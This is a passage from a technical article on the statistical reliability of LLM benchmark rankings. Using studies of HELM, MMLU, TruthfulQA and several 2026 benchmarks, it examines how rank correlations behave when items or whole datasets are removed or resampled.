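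| Datasets | Items per dataset | Error variance from datasets | Error variance from items | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 100 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 500 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

Perlitz and colleagues found that in HELM, discarding nine tenths of the items barely lowers R, while spreading a total of 16,000 items over 4 datasets instead of 16 lowers it a lot.

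For a large panel of models on the benchmark with 16 datasets of 1,000 items, randomly removing half the items gives an expected ρ of 0.998. Removing half the datasets gives 0.93, and a ranking on 16 new datasets would correlate with the original at only 0.85. The 0.998 is correct, but it describes how well the ranking would hold on new items from the same 16 datasets.

In this example, a model's results on two items from the same dataset correlate at only 0.03 after adjusting for the model's overall performance and the items' easiness. But with 1,000 items in each dataset, even this small correlation makes the error variance about 32 times what it would be if all the items were independent.

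Zhang and Hardt compared random groups of items with real tasks. They randomly divided the 1,000 image categories of ImageNet, a computer vision benchmark, into 20 groups and treated each group as a task. Then they searched for the unequal weighting of the tasks that would most disturb the ranking of 112 models. Even the worst weighting they found had little effect, because each random group resembled the whole dataset. They did the same with the OpenLLM leaderboard, whose tasks include common sense, mathematics and science questions. There, the worst weighting reversed 54 percent of the pairs among the top 100 models, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of −0.08 and means the two rankings were essentially unrelated. On SuperGLUE, a set of more similar language tasks, it reversed 12 percent.

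### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, present a ranking method, earlier called RankLLM, that gives models more credit for answering difficult questions. They ranked 30 models on 35,550 questions from six datasets, then removed each dataset in turn and ranked the models again. The mean ρ between the new rankings and the full-set ranking was 0.984. The table's last column converts each correlation into the typical number of places a model moved.

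| Dataset removed | Questions | Share of all questions | ρ | Typical move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 28% | 0.960 | 2.4 places |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 34% | 0.963 | 2.4 places |
| MATH | 5,000 | 14% | 0.988 | 1.3 places |
| BBH | 6,511 | 18% | 0.997 | 0.6 places |
| GSM8k | 1,319 | 4% | 0.997 | 0.6 places |
| GPQA | 646 | 2% | 0.997 | 0.6 places |

The two largest datasets had the most influence, but a dataset's influence also depends on whether it ranks the models differently from the other datasets. Removing the 6,511 questions of BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems, changed the ranking no more than removing the 646 questions of GPQA.

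Removing the same number of questions at random would have changed the ranking much less. Removing 10,042 of the 35,550 questions at random typically changes a model's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and accuracies in this panel differ by tens of points. The comparison is only approximate because the method weights questions by difficulty, but the 2.4-place movement after removing HellaSwag clearly comes from what HellaSwag measures.

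Zhang, Hu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that their ranking is robust to the choice of datasets. The ranking is robust to losing any one of the six, but this doesn't establish that six other datasets would give the same ranking, because the two rankings in each comparison share five datasets. Even if no model were consistently better than another across datasets, removing one of six equal datasets would give an expected ρ of about 0.89 for 30 models. If the six are treated as equal units, a mean ρ of 0.984 implies a reliability of about 0.85, and a ρ of roughly 0.84 with the ranking on six new datasets of the same kind. These estimates are rough because there are so few datasets and their sizes differ so much.

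### How rankings vary across the subjects of MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed the answers of 15 models to 100 questions per subject, with each question worded in 100 prompts. They used the pairwise method described earlier to give each model a range of possible ranks.

Neuhof and Benjamini ran the analysis several times on the same answers, changing only the unit they treated as a random draw. The average gap between two models stayed the same, but its standard error changed. When every combination of a question and a prompt was a separate unit, each model had a single definite rank. When the subject was the unit, the models' ranges of possible ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. When the prompt was the unit, the models were again clearly separated.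 Because there were fewer subjects than prompts, they repeated the prompt analysis with only 57 prompts, and the result held.

They explain that treating the combinations as independent understates the uncertainty, because answers to the same question or in the same subject are related. A conclusion reached that way applies only to this set of questions. Some of the contrast may come from repeated questions, since the 570,000 combinations contain only 5,700 different questions. The comparison across the whole benchmark has no version that uses the question as the unit. The subjects still differ a great deal. In 27 of the 57, at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three, so those subjects hardly separated the models. This may partly reflect small samples, as each subject has only 100 questions.

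The choice of subjects matters for HELM because, to save computation, it uses only five of MMLU's 57, which Liang and colleagues list as abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. In a companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found no detectable difference between their 15 models in abstract algebra, but high school macroeconomics separated the same models into distinct groups. Rankings also vary across HELM Lite's other datasets. GPT-4 led overall, but six of the tests had six different leaders, including Yi 34B on questions about stories and Llama 2 70B on one set of search queries.

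The companion paper also predicts a model's rank on a subject that the benchmark does not yet include. It computes the model's range of ranks in each known subject, then forms an interval from a low quantile of the lower ends to a high quantile of the upper ends. Neuhof and Benjamini built these intervals from 47 MMLU subjects and checked them on the other ten. They set the intervals to cover the true rank on a new subject at least 45 percent of the time, which is a low target, and a higher one would make the intervals wider. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked consistently across subjects, but the other models' ranks varied.

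### How to resample whole groups

To run the test, a benchmark maker who already has the table of scores needs only a label for each item that gives its dataset, subject or source document.

1. Remove one group at a time, rank the models on the rest, and report the correlation and the leader separately for each group. An average can hide the one group that matters, as the mean of 0.984 does in the EIP results.
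2. Draw whole groups with replacement, as many as the benchmark has. Keep every item in each group drawn, and count a group twice if it comes up twice.
3. Combine the scores with the benchmark's own formula, whether that is an average over items, an average over datasets or a mean win rate.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and report the spread of the correlations and how often the leader stays first.
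5. To remove the overlap, use the split-half method on whole groups instead of single items.

Resampling the items within each group as well is usually unnecessary. A group's average already contains the noise from its own items, so a second round of resampling would count that noise twice.

The bootstrap still has difficulty with near-ties, a problem Hall and Miller identified. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals for ranks on a single task contained the true ranks 98 percent of the time when no models were tied, but 66 percent of the time when some were. Intervals based on tests of each pair of models contained the true ranks at least 98 percent of the time in both cases.

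The small number of scenarios in HELM limits what the test can establish. The 16 scenarios can be split in half in 6,435 ways, but every split uses the same 16, so drawing more splits does not make up for having so few scenarios.

Resampling groups also assumes that the benchmark's makers could have chosen other groups that were just as suitable. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption would be wrong for a benchmark whose datasets cover every known type of capability or follow from a theory. If a hospital wants to compare models on only five specific tasks, those tasks are not a sample from a larger set, and removing single items is the right test. HELM's five MMLU subjects are a sample, because its makers chose them from 57 to save computation and could have chosen another five.

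## Six benchmarks of 2026 that tested their own rankings

Outside researchers tested HELM's ranking, but by 2026 some benchmark makers were running the removal test on their own rankings and publishing the result with the benchmark. Two of these benchmarks were mentioned earlier: CompanionBench, on which Liu and colleagues rank 28 AI systems as emotional companions, and KINA, the 899-question exam on which Jin and colleagues rank 42 models. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to re-rank models on older benchmarks where the best scores have become almost equal. The other three each rank only a few models. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) ranks six video generators, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ranks five language models as content moderators, and *MolP2SBench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ranks seven models on chemistry problems.

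The table shows one or two tests from each benchmark. The last column gives the average that equally good models would reach with the same share of items kept, adjusted for the size of the panel. It has a dash where the test removed questions about the same videos, because the formula assumes independent items.

| Benchmark | Models | Full set | Share kept | Draws | Average result | Equal models |
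|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompanionBench | 28 | 496 conversations | 40% | 100 | ρ = 0.987 | 0.60 |
| SEAL | 8 | tasks from three older benchmarks | about 50% | 30 | ρ = 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.63 |
| KINA | top 10 of 42 | 899 questions | 50% | 1,000 | τ = 0.89 | 0.50 |
| WorldJen, questions | 6 | 10 questions per quality | 10% | 200 | ρ = 1.000 | – |
| WorldJen, prompts | 6 | 50 prompts | 80% | 500 | ρ = 0.972 | 0.81 |
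| Safety-Flag, accuracy | 5 | seven sets of about 200 items | 75% | 200 | ρ = 1.000 | 0.76 |
| Safety-Flag, calibration | 5 | seven sets of about 200 items | 75% | 200 | ρ = 0.946 | 0.76 |
| MolP2SBench | 7 | 136 task families | 74% | 1,000 | ρ = 0.940 to 0.999 | 0.77 |

All the results are well above what equally capable models would produce, so each ranking reflects some real differences between models. But the results can't be compared with one another, because the tests differ in the share of items kept, the coefficient used, the number of models and the spread of their scores.

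### High averages with close neighbours

CompanionBench has the largest panel. 200 of its 496 English items are enough to recover the broad order, with a mean ρ of 0.987 and a minimum of 0.969. If the systems did not differ, ρ would average about 0.62 in a large panel and 0.60 in a panel of 28. On the Chinese version, 200 items give a mean ρ of 0.996.

The top of the English ranking is less certain. The top three systems score 8.27, 8.24 and 8.21 out of ten, and Liu and colleagues treat them as tied because their confidence intervals overlap. ρ can be high despite such a tie, because swapping two neighbours among 28 models lowers it by only 0.0005.

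Jin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting Kendall's correlation for only the top ten models, along with first-place retention, the share of subsamples in which the leader stays first. They drew 1,000 subsamples at each size and kept the mix of disciplines fixed.

| Share of KINA kept | τ, top ten | Pairs reversed, out of 45 | First-place retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 2.5 | 94% |
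| 70% | 0.93 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.7 | 100% |

The third column follows from the second. Converting each τ to a reliability gives 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98, so the three rows describe the same ranking. τ rises only because the subsamples contain more of the full set. With a reliability of 0.97, the ranking from a new set of 899 questions would match the original ranking at a τ of about 0.84, or three or four reversed pairs.

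Jin and colleagues think the results support using a compact benchmark, but they warn that KINA cannot resolve gaps below about 2 percentage points at the 95 percent level. Seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten are below 2 points, as are 36 of the 41 in the full table.

The first-place figures suggest that the 2-point threshold is too low, at least for the leader. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview leads Claude-Opus-4.6 by 3.25 points. A 2-point threshold implies that the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1 point (2/1.96 = 1.02). Randomly removing half the questions typically changes the difference by about that much, so Claude-Opus-4.6 should overtake Gemini in fewer than one draw in a thousand. Gemini lost first place in 6 percent of draws, which would require a standard error of about 2 points and a threshold of about 4, more than Gemini's lead.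 There may be an unusual number of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, which would make their difference noisier than most. The figures may also change, because Jin and colleagues describe them as coming from a preliminary run.

### How few values ρ can take in a small panel

When no models tie, the rank differences add up to zero, so the sum of their squares is always even. The smallest change is therefore a swap of two neighbours, which makes Σd² equal to 2, a big step in a small panel.

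| Models | Fall in ρ from one swap of neighbours | Possible values of ρ from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 1.0, 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.057 | 1.000, 0.943 |
| 7 | 0.036 | 1.000, 0.964, 0.929 |
| 8 | 0.024 | 1.000, 0.976, 0.952, 0.929, 0.905 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 9 values |
| 28 | 0.0005 | 183 values |

With five models, a single draw can't give a ρ of 0.95. A published mean of 0.95 is an average over draws that preserved the order and draws that changed it, and the reader needs to know how many there were of each.

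For Safety-Flag, Hu turned seven existing safety datasets into one task, in which a model decides whether to flag a text as unsafe. Each dataset supplies about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. Hu ranked five models by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to the "flag" and "do not flag" categories, and separately by calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Hu then drew smaller samples from every dataset, 200 times at each size.

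| Items per dataset | Mean ρ, macro-F1 | Same macro-F1 order | Mean ρ, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.992 | 92% of draws | 0.872 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 100% of draws | 0.944 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 100% of draws | 0.946 |

The calibration ranking is less stable than the macro-F1 ranking mostly because two models have nearly the same calibration error. The macro-F1 scores are 0.824, 0.793, 0.733, 0.639 and 0.443, with at least 0.03 between neighbours. The calibration errors are 0.127, 0.168, 0.195, 0.197 and 0.368. The models at 0.195 and 0.197 are so close that their order in a subsample is nearly random. If they swap in half the draws and nothing else changes, ρ is 1 in half the draws and 0.9 in the other half, for a mean of 0.95. Hu's results at 100 and 150 items match this almost exactly.

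This is also why 50 more items per dataset raised the mean by only 0.002. A sample of this size is too small to detect a gap of 0.002. At 50 items the mean is well below 0.95, so other models must be changing rank too.

Hu also removed each of the seven datasets in turn. The macro-F1 ranking never changed, but the calibration ranking changed in five of the seven cases. Without Aegis, a dataset of user prompts and conversations, the calibration ranking's ρ with the full ranking was 0.70. With five models, that means Σd² was 6, as when one model moves two places and two others move one place each. A swap between the two nearly tied models can't cause that alone. Aegis contains only a seventh of the items, yet removing it changed the ranking more than removing a quarter of the items at random, which gave an average ρ of 0.946. As with HELM, the choice of datasets matters more than the choice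 of items within them, but here only for the calibration ranking.

A perfect correlation is also less impressive when the panel is small. Six models can appear in 720 different orders, so a random order matches a given one with probability 1/720, or 0.0014. Inbasekar and colleagues report this p-value for the exact match between their AI judge's ranking and the human viewers' ranking. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance, but it doesn't show that the judge can separate models of similar quality. Inbasekar and colleagues say the result should be read as agreement about three tiers of models.

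### How the gaps between models determine ρ

A removal test gives a high correlation when the gaps between models are large compared with the noise from removing items. MolP2SBench shows the effect of the gaps almost in isolation because it ranks the same seven models eleven times on the same problems.

In each problem, a model sees a molecule with a part missing and a calculated physical property, such as the molecule's infrared spectrum, and chooses the missing part from two to four candidates. The researchers then swap in another candidate's property and check whether the model changes its answer. The two tests count equally toward the score. Xie and colleagues publish a separate ranking for each of eleven ways of presenting a property.

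The benchmark groups each problem with its altered versions as a family, and its ranking test removed whole families instead of single answers. This is the right choice because answers about the same molecule are related. Each of the 1,000 draws kept 100 of the 136 families. Three of the eleven rankings show the range of results.

| Property shown to the models | Scores of the seven models (%) | Mean ρ | Whole order survives | Average change in score |
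|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared spectrum | 93.1, 90.7, 88.5, 82.4, 68.6, 58.2, 38.9 | 0.999 | 97% of draws | 0.9 points |
| Electric dipole strength | 69.4, 64.6, 62.2, 59.7, 45.5, 44.2, 37.5 | 0.987 | 62% of draws | 1.3 points |
| Hydrogen NMR peaks | 70.6, 55.4, 55.2, 38.4, 37.8, 36.9, 35.5 | 0.940 | 20% of draws | 1.1 points |

Removing families changed the scores by about one point in all three cases. The infrared ranking survived because its smallest gap is 2.2 points. In the hydrogen ranking, second and third place are 0.2 points apart, and the bottom four models all score within 2.2 points of the 37.7 percent expected from guessing. Their order is largely due to chance and changed in most draws.

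Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark's rankings as stable when many families are removed. This is true of the infrared ranking and of two combined rankings that average over eleven kinds of input. The first combined ranking is based on how much models rely on the property, and the second on how readily they respond to a change in it. With 100 families, the full order of the first was unchanged in 99.3 percent of draws, and that of the second in 97.7 percent. The description doesn't fit the hydrogen ranking well, since four draws in five produced a different order.

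WorldJen had the most striking result of the six benchmarks, a ρ of 1.000 with nine tenths of the questions removed. Inbasekar and colleagues generated one video per model for each of 50 prompts. An AI judge scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten questions about each of up to 16 qualities, such as smooth motion or believable physics. When the researchers kept only one randomly drawn question per quality, the six models stayed in the same order in all 200 draws.

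Their two main reasons are that the gaps between the models are wide and that one question per quality still leaves about 800 answers per model. They also caution that one question per quality would probably not be enough for models whose scores are within 0.1 points of each other.

The published scores do not fit the first reason well. Inbasekar and colleagues report a gap of more than 1.5 points between the best and worst models, but the averages on their leaderboard are 4.32, 4.27, 4.10, 4.07, 4.01 and 3.82, a gap of half a point. Three pairs of neighbours are within 0.1. The third and fourth models are only 0.03 apart, while a typical model's score varied by about 0.035 from draw to draw. Those two models could keep their order in 200 draws only if nearly all of that variation was common to both. This is possible if every draw used the same questions for all the models and some questions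 were easier than others.

The second reason matters more, but the number of answers is not the important quantity. Inbasekar and colleagues ran a separate test in which they removed whole prompts, with 500 draws at each size.

| Prompts kept | Mean ρ | Whole order survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 0.875 | 13.2% of draws |
| 20 of 50 | 0.944 | 33.2% of draws |
| 30 of 50 | 0.959 | 39.0% of draws |
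| 40 of 50 | 0.972 | 54.4% of draws |
| 50 of 50 | 1.000 | 100% of draws |

Keeping ten prompts and all their questions leaves about 1,600 answers per model, twice as many as keeping 50 prompts and one question per quality. Yet the ranking stayed the same in only 13.2 percent of the ten-prompt draws. Each video is judged on many questions, so a model that gets lucky on one prompt scores better on many of them. Removing only questions keeps all 50 videos, so it can't reveal that luck.

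The last row of the table is 100 percent by construction, because it compares the full set with itself. Inbasekar and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that the ranking is reliable despite the models' overlapping confidence intervals. The row above is more informative, because it shows that removing ten prompts changes the order nearly half the time. Their bootstrap, which draws 50 prompts with replacement, also shows that the order is uncertain. It gives the leading model, Veo 3.1 Fast, a rating of 1652 with an interval from 1590 to 1728, which includes the 1628 of the runner-up, Kling v2.6 Pro. Inbasekar and colleagues accept that 50 prompts are not enough to tell which of the two is better.

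### Why adding weak models raises ρ

A benchmark maker can raise ρ without changing any questions by including models that are clearly worse than the rest. These models finish at the bottom in every draw, so they add nothing to Σd². But they make the panel larger, and the formula for ρ divides Σd² by a number that grows roughly with the cube of the panel's size.

Suppose m models have a correlation of ρ, and further models join that always come last in the same order, for a total of M. Then

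1 − ρ(new) = (1 − ρ) × m(m² − 1) / (M(M² − 1))

The multiplier for Kendall's correlation is m(m − 1)/(M(M − 1)), which shrinks more slowly. The next table starts with ten models and adds ten weak ones.

| Ten models alone | ρ with ten weak models added |
|---|---|
| ρ = 0.90 | 0.988 |
| ρ = 0.80 | 0.975 |
| ρ = 0.50 | 0.938 |
| ρ = 0 | 0.876 |

In the last row, the subsample puts the ten better models in an order unrelated to the original, but ρ is still 0.876. Adding even five weak models to a panel of ten raises ρ from 0.80 to 0.94. Models that always come first have the same effect.

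The larger panel does contain more pairs that the benchmark can order with confidence, which helps someone choosing among all 20 models. But most people use a leaderboard to choose among the models near the top, and the added pairs don't help with that choice.

CompanionBench has a group of weak systems like this. In English, 23 of its 28 systems score between 7.36 and 8.27, and the other five score 6.99, 6.57, 6.56, 5.83 and 4.28. Leaving out those five reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 0.84 to 0.27. If the five never change places in a subsample, the same 200-item draws would give the remaining 23 a mean ρ of about 0.977, compared with 0.987 for all 28, and the lowest value would fall from 0.969 to about 0.944. The ranking would still be good, but ρ would fall short of 1 by nearly twice as much, although no score has changed.

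By contrast, Jin and colleagues' use of only the top ten models in KINA probably made the correlation they report, 0.89, lower than it would have been over all 42. The scores of the full set range from 14.49 to 53.17 percent and are about twice as spread out as those of the top ten. The top-ten correlation is more useful, though, because it describes the models that readers are most likely to compare.

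For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues chose eight strong models with close original scores. SEAL ranks them by running a knockout tournament between their answers to each task instead of using those scores. An AI judge compares the answers in pairs, and a second AI model writes more detailed criteria for the later rounds. SEAL then combines each model's places across the tasks into a ranking.

Chen and colleagues randomly selected about half the tasks in each benchmark, repeating the draw with 30 seeds. The mean ρ was 0.97 for HumanEval, 0.95 for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 0.98 for MMLU. The lowest values were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91, and the same model came first in every draw. They conclude that half the tasks are enough to recover the main structure of the ranking.

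These numbers are a stronger result for a panel of eight close competitors than they would be for a mixed panel. The means imply a reliability between 0.90 and 0.96. But with eight models, a ρ of about 0.90 can still mean that every model has swapped places with a neighbour, or that two models two places apart have traded positions.

A ranking's stability depends on how far apart the models are on the score that produces it. SEAL's tournament spreads the models out more than the original scores do, by a factor of 1.3 on MMLU, 2.1 on HumanEval and 10.5 on GSM8K, so models that are nearly tied on the number of right answers can be well separated in the SEAL ranking. Wider gaps don't by themselves make the new order better. On GSM8K, SEAL's full ranking agreed with those from half-sized subsamples at 0.95, but it had a ρ of only 0.83 with the ranking it is meant to approximate, which Chen and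 colleagues produced by comparing every pair of answers.

### When a benchmark needs more items than its ranking does

In CompanionBench, 200 conversations were enough for the overall ranking, but Liu and colleagues kept about 500 because the benchmark also reports finer-grained results, which depend on fewer conversations.

One of the ten abilities the benchmark grades is "calibrated challenge", which means disagreeing with a user at the right moment and in the right way. Occasions for it arise in 6.4 to 29.4 percent of the English conversations, depending on the system, with a median of 19.8 percent. A sample of 200 would therefore contain about 40 relevant conversations for a typical system and only about 13 for the system with the fewest. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking on this ability settled only with 300 or more conversations. The ranking on the deepest personal disclosure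 a system gets from a simulated user also took 300 or more to settle, because a few unusually open conversations determine the result.

The benchmark also breaks its results down by subject, such as grief, work or friendship. The median subject has 28 of the 500 conversations. If the benchmark had only 200 conversations, the median subject would have about 11, too few for a separate ranking of the 28 systems.

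These subject rankings help check whether CompanionBench shares the problem found in HELM, where the choice of datasets changed the order. For the 16 subjects in English, ρ with the overall ranking runs from 0.845 to 0.953. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower values to small samples, since ρ rises closely with the number of conversations in a subject. Given the reliability of about 0.98 found earlier, a random draw of 24 conversations from the full set should give a ρ of about 0.86. The three subjects with 24 conversations have values of 0.875, 0.875 and 0.897. A random draw of 54 should give about 0.93, and the subject with 54 has 0.952. The estimate is rough, partly because the subject rankings use only one of the three AI judges. Still, the systems' order within a subject agrees with the overall order at least as well as a random sample of the same size would. For CompanionBench, unlike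 HELM, removing single items seems to capture most of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of material.

### Which figures tell the reader most

For a small panel of models, the share of draws in which the whole order stays the same is easier to interpret than ρ. Xie and colleagues report both for every ranking. With the dipole property, the mean ρ was 0.987, but the order changed in 38 percent of draws. These figures are consistent because swapping two adjacent models among seven lowers ρ by only 0.036. If no draw had more than one such swap, a mean of 0.987 would correspond to a change in about 38 percent of draws.

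The share of intact orders becomes less useful as the panel grows. With 28 systems and several near-ties, almost every subsample changes the order somewhere, if only trivially. For such a panel, a benchmark maker can report how often each pair of neighbours keeps its order. In Safety-Flag's calibration ranking, this would have immediately identified the one tied pair. First-place retention is a similar figure for the top position, but it counts every model that might take the lead.

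Reporting results at several sample sizes also helps, as long as the largest is not the full set. Readers can then convert each correlation into a reliability and check whether the values agree, as they do for CompanionBench and KINA. Papers should also include the models' scores, which were needed to trace Hu's calibration result to a gap of 0.002 and to see that four of the models in MolP2SBench's hydrogen ranking scored close to chance.

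Every subsample reuses the scores in the original table, so a removal test also doesn't measure noise in the judging. Benchmark makers can measure that noise by running the AI judge again. Chen and colleagues ran SEAL four times on all of HumanEval with the same answers. Between pairs of runs, the rankings had an average ρ of 0.972 and a minimum of 0.952, about the same as the 0.97 they found between half the tasks and the full set. The same model came first in all four runs.

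Rerunning the judge changed CompanionBench's English ranking more than removing conversations did. When Liu and colleagues repeated the judging with the same settings, the two English rankings had a ρ of 0.953, which corresponds to a typical move of 2.5 places. Removing 296 of the 496 conversations typically moved a model 1.3 places. The repeated Chinese rankings had a ρ of 0.996, so the problem was specific to the English version. More English conversations would reduce both kinds of noise, but from the removal test alone, 200 would have seemed enough.

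## TruthfulQA: random subsets as a yardstick

Researchers sometimes remove items from a benchmark because the items are faulty or because a shorter benchmark costs less to run. This usually changes the ranking a little, but so would removing the same number of items at random. Random subsets therefore provide a reference level. If a deliberate removal changes the ranking no more than random removals do, the change may come only from having fewer items.

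Namjoo and colleagues use random subsets of TruthfulQA this way in *Judging by the Cover*. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. The original benchmark has 817 questions. In 2025 its makers released a version in which a model chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer, and 790 of the questions have such a pair.

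### Removing pairs whose wording gives away the answer

Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick out the correct answers without seeing the questions. It uses six features of an answer's wording: whether it opens with a negation, how many negative words it contains, how often it hedges with words like "probably", how many words it has, how long they are, and how varied they are. The classifier is right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of its success comes from negation. For example, the word "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

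The researchers measure this leakage by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 means the wording doesn't help the classifier tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The full set has an AUC of 0.715. Their method, Audit-Prune, lowers the AUC in four steps.

1. Fit the classifier and note how much weight it gives each feature.
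2. Score every pair. For each feature, check whether the pair's two answers differ in the same direction as correct and incorrect answers do across the dataset. If so, multiply the size of the difference by the feature's weight and add the result to the pair's score.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier, and repeat until the AUC is 0.53 or less.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that leave the AUC at or below 0.53.

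The last step restored 89 pairs, bringing the set to 476. On this set, called TruthfulQA-476, the classifier is right only 52.2 percent of the time.

### Comparing the cleaned set with random subsets

Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open-weight models on the full set and on the cleaned set. The two rankings had a ρ of 0.915, with a 95 percent interval from 0.81 to 0.99, which corresponds to a typical move of 1.7 places. The ρ alone isn't enough to tell whether the models moved because of which pairs the cleaning removed or just because it removed 314 of them.

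The researchers drew 50 random subsets of 476 pairs. The model rankings on these subsets had a mean ρ of 0.961 with the full-set ranking, with a standard deviation of 0.034, which corresponds to a model typically moving 1.1 places. The cleaning may have changed the ranking more than random removal does, but the evidence is weak, because four of the 50 random subsets (8 percent) had a lower ρ than the cleaned set.

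The random subsets also show that the ranking reflects real differences between the models. If the 14 models were equally good, the formula given earlier would predict an average ρ of about 0.72 with this share of items kept.

### How many random draws the comparison needs

The same paper compares cleaning methods using a separate group of ten random subsets at each of several sizes. At 476 pairs, these subsets had a mean ρ of 0.945 and a standard deviation of 0.039. The two means, 0.961 and 0.945, are compatible because they differ by 0.016 and have standard errors of about 0.005 and 0.012, respectively.

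But the choice between them affects how unusual the cleaned set looks. Its ρ is 0.046 (1.4 standard deviations) below the first mean and 0.030 (0.8 standard deviations) below the second.

Ten draws are far too few to estimate how often a random subset falls below the cleaned set. If the true rate is 8 percent, 43 percent of ten-draw experiments would contain no subset below it. Even with 50 draws, the true rate could be from about 3 to 19 percent. A thousand draws would narrow this to between 6 and 10 percent and require very little computation.

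There is only one cleaned set, which is another source of uncertainty that more random draws would not remove. Small changes to the cleaning target gave different correlations. Audit-Prune kept 493 pairs with a maximum AUC of 0.54, giving a ρ of 0.922, and 497 pairs with a maximum of 0.57, giving a ρ of 0.991. This is probably because some of the 14 models have nearly equal scores, so a few pairs can decide their order. The panel includes several small, old models, such as DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 Large, which may all score close to chance.

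### When a lower correlation may be an improvement

Suppose some models choose answers partly by their wording and others do not. The full-set ranking then reflects both truthfulness and the use of this shortcut, so removing the pairs that reward the shortcut should change the order. A ρ of 1 would mean that the cleaning had left the order unchanged. For this reason, Namjoo and colleagues accept that a cleaned benchmark need not preserve the original ranking.

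A random subset preserves the benchmark's properties, including the fault. The next table compares Audit-Prune with random removal and with AFLite, an older filter. AFLite removes the pairs that a group of classifiers find easiest to predict from embeddings, numerical representations of the answers' text.

| Pairs kept | Audit-Prune: ρ | Audit-Prune: AUC | AFLite: ρ | AFLite: AUC | Random: ρ | Random: AUC |
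|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.925 | 0.519 | 0.960 | 0.586 | 0.951 | 0.710 |
| 476 | 0.915 | 0.528 | 0.951 | 0.603 | 0.945 | 0.715 |
| 536 | 0.976 | 0.556 | 0.939 | 0.610 | 0.964 | 0.716 |
| 588 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.975 | 0.640 | 0.971 | 0.713 |

Random subsets leak as much as the full set at every size. Audit-Prune always removes the most leakage, but it has the lowest ρ of the three methods at three of the four sizes. Someone who chose the method with the highest ρ would therefore usually pick one that removes less leakage.

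A low ρ is not evidence of improvement either, because removing good items also lowers it. Other evidence is needed to support the cleaned set. With a language model's help, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs that reverse the usual cues, putting the negations and hedges in the false answers. They then trained nine classifiers to recognise true answers, each using a different language model's internal representation of the text.

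All nine models did better on the new pairs after training on the cleaned set than after training on random subsets of the same size. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, was 45 percent accurate after training on the cleaned set, 24 percent after random subsets and 27 percent after the full set. On 131 questions with naturally worded answers, none of the nine differed significantly between training on the cleaned set and training on the full set.

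A classifier trained on the removed pairs therefore learns a shortcut. But the 14 ranked models answered the questions without learning from them, and the experiment does not measure how much they relied on the wording, so it is indirect evidence that the new ranking is better.

Two less favourable explanations could also account for the lower ρ. First, some of the removed pairs may have been sound. A question about a misconception often deserves a negative answer, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model can choose "nothing happens" because it knows the facts. Second, cleaning changed the mix of topics. The cleaned set keeps 1 of 10 pairs on politics, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions, but 78 of 100 in the general "misconceptions" category. A random subset keeps about 60 percent of each category. If the models' strengths differ by topic, the change in topics alone could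 change their order.

A stricter yardstick would use random subsets with the same number of pairs from each topic as the cleaned set. If the cleaned set still had an unusually low ρ, the change in topics could not be the reason.

### Choosing the right yardstick when the items are new

Comparing random subsets with the full set suits TruthfulQA-476 because the cleaned set is also part of the full set, and the overlap raises both correlations. Items from a different benchmark have no such overlap, so this yardstick is too demanding for them.

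*BenchBrowser* is a case of this kind. Diddee and colleagues' tool searches more than 20 benchmark suites for items that fit a use such as "solving puzzles". They tested whether those items rank models in the same order as a benchmark dedicated to that use. For each use, they ranked eight models and calculated two values of Kendall's τ, averaging each over 50 random draws.

- The first compares the ranking on the retrieved items with the ranking on an equal number of items drawn from the dedicated benchmark.
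- The second is the control. It compares the ranking on a random subset of the dedicated benchmark, about as large as the retrieved set, with the ranking on the whole of it.

They subtract the first value from the second and treat a large difference as a sign that the retrieved items measure something else. The sets should be the same size because a ranking from 30 items would differ from almost any other ranking more than a ranking from 300 would.

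The control still has an advantage, because its subset is part of the benchmark it is compared with. Suppose a dedicated benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the tool retrieves a fifth as many items. The control would average a τ of 0.64. An equally small set of new items that measured exactly the same ability would have a τ of only 0.44 with a random subset of the benchmark. The difference of 0.20 would look like a disagreement about the ability, although it comes only from the overlap and the small samples.

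Comparing two random subsets of equal size is a fairer control. Diddee and colleagues ran this comparison as a check, and on most tasks it gave values close to those from the main control. The overlap therefore probably explains little of the larger differences they found.

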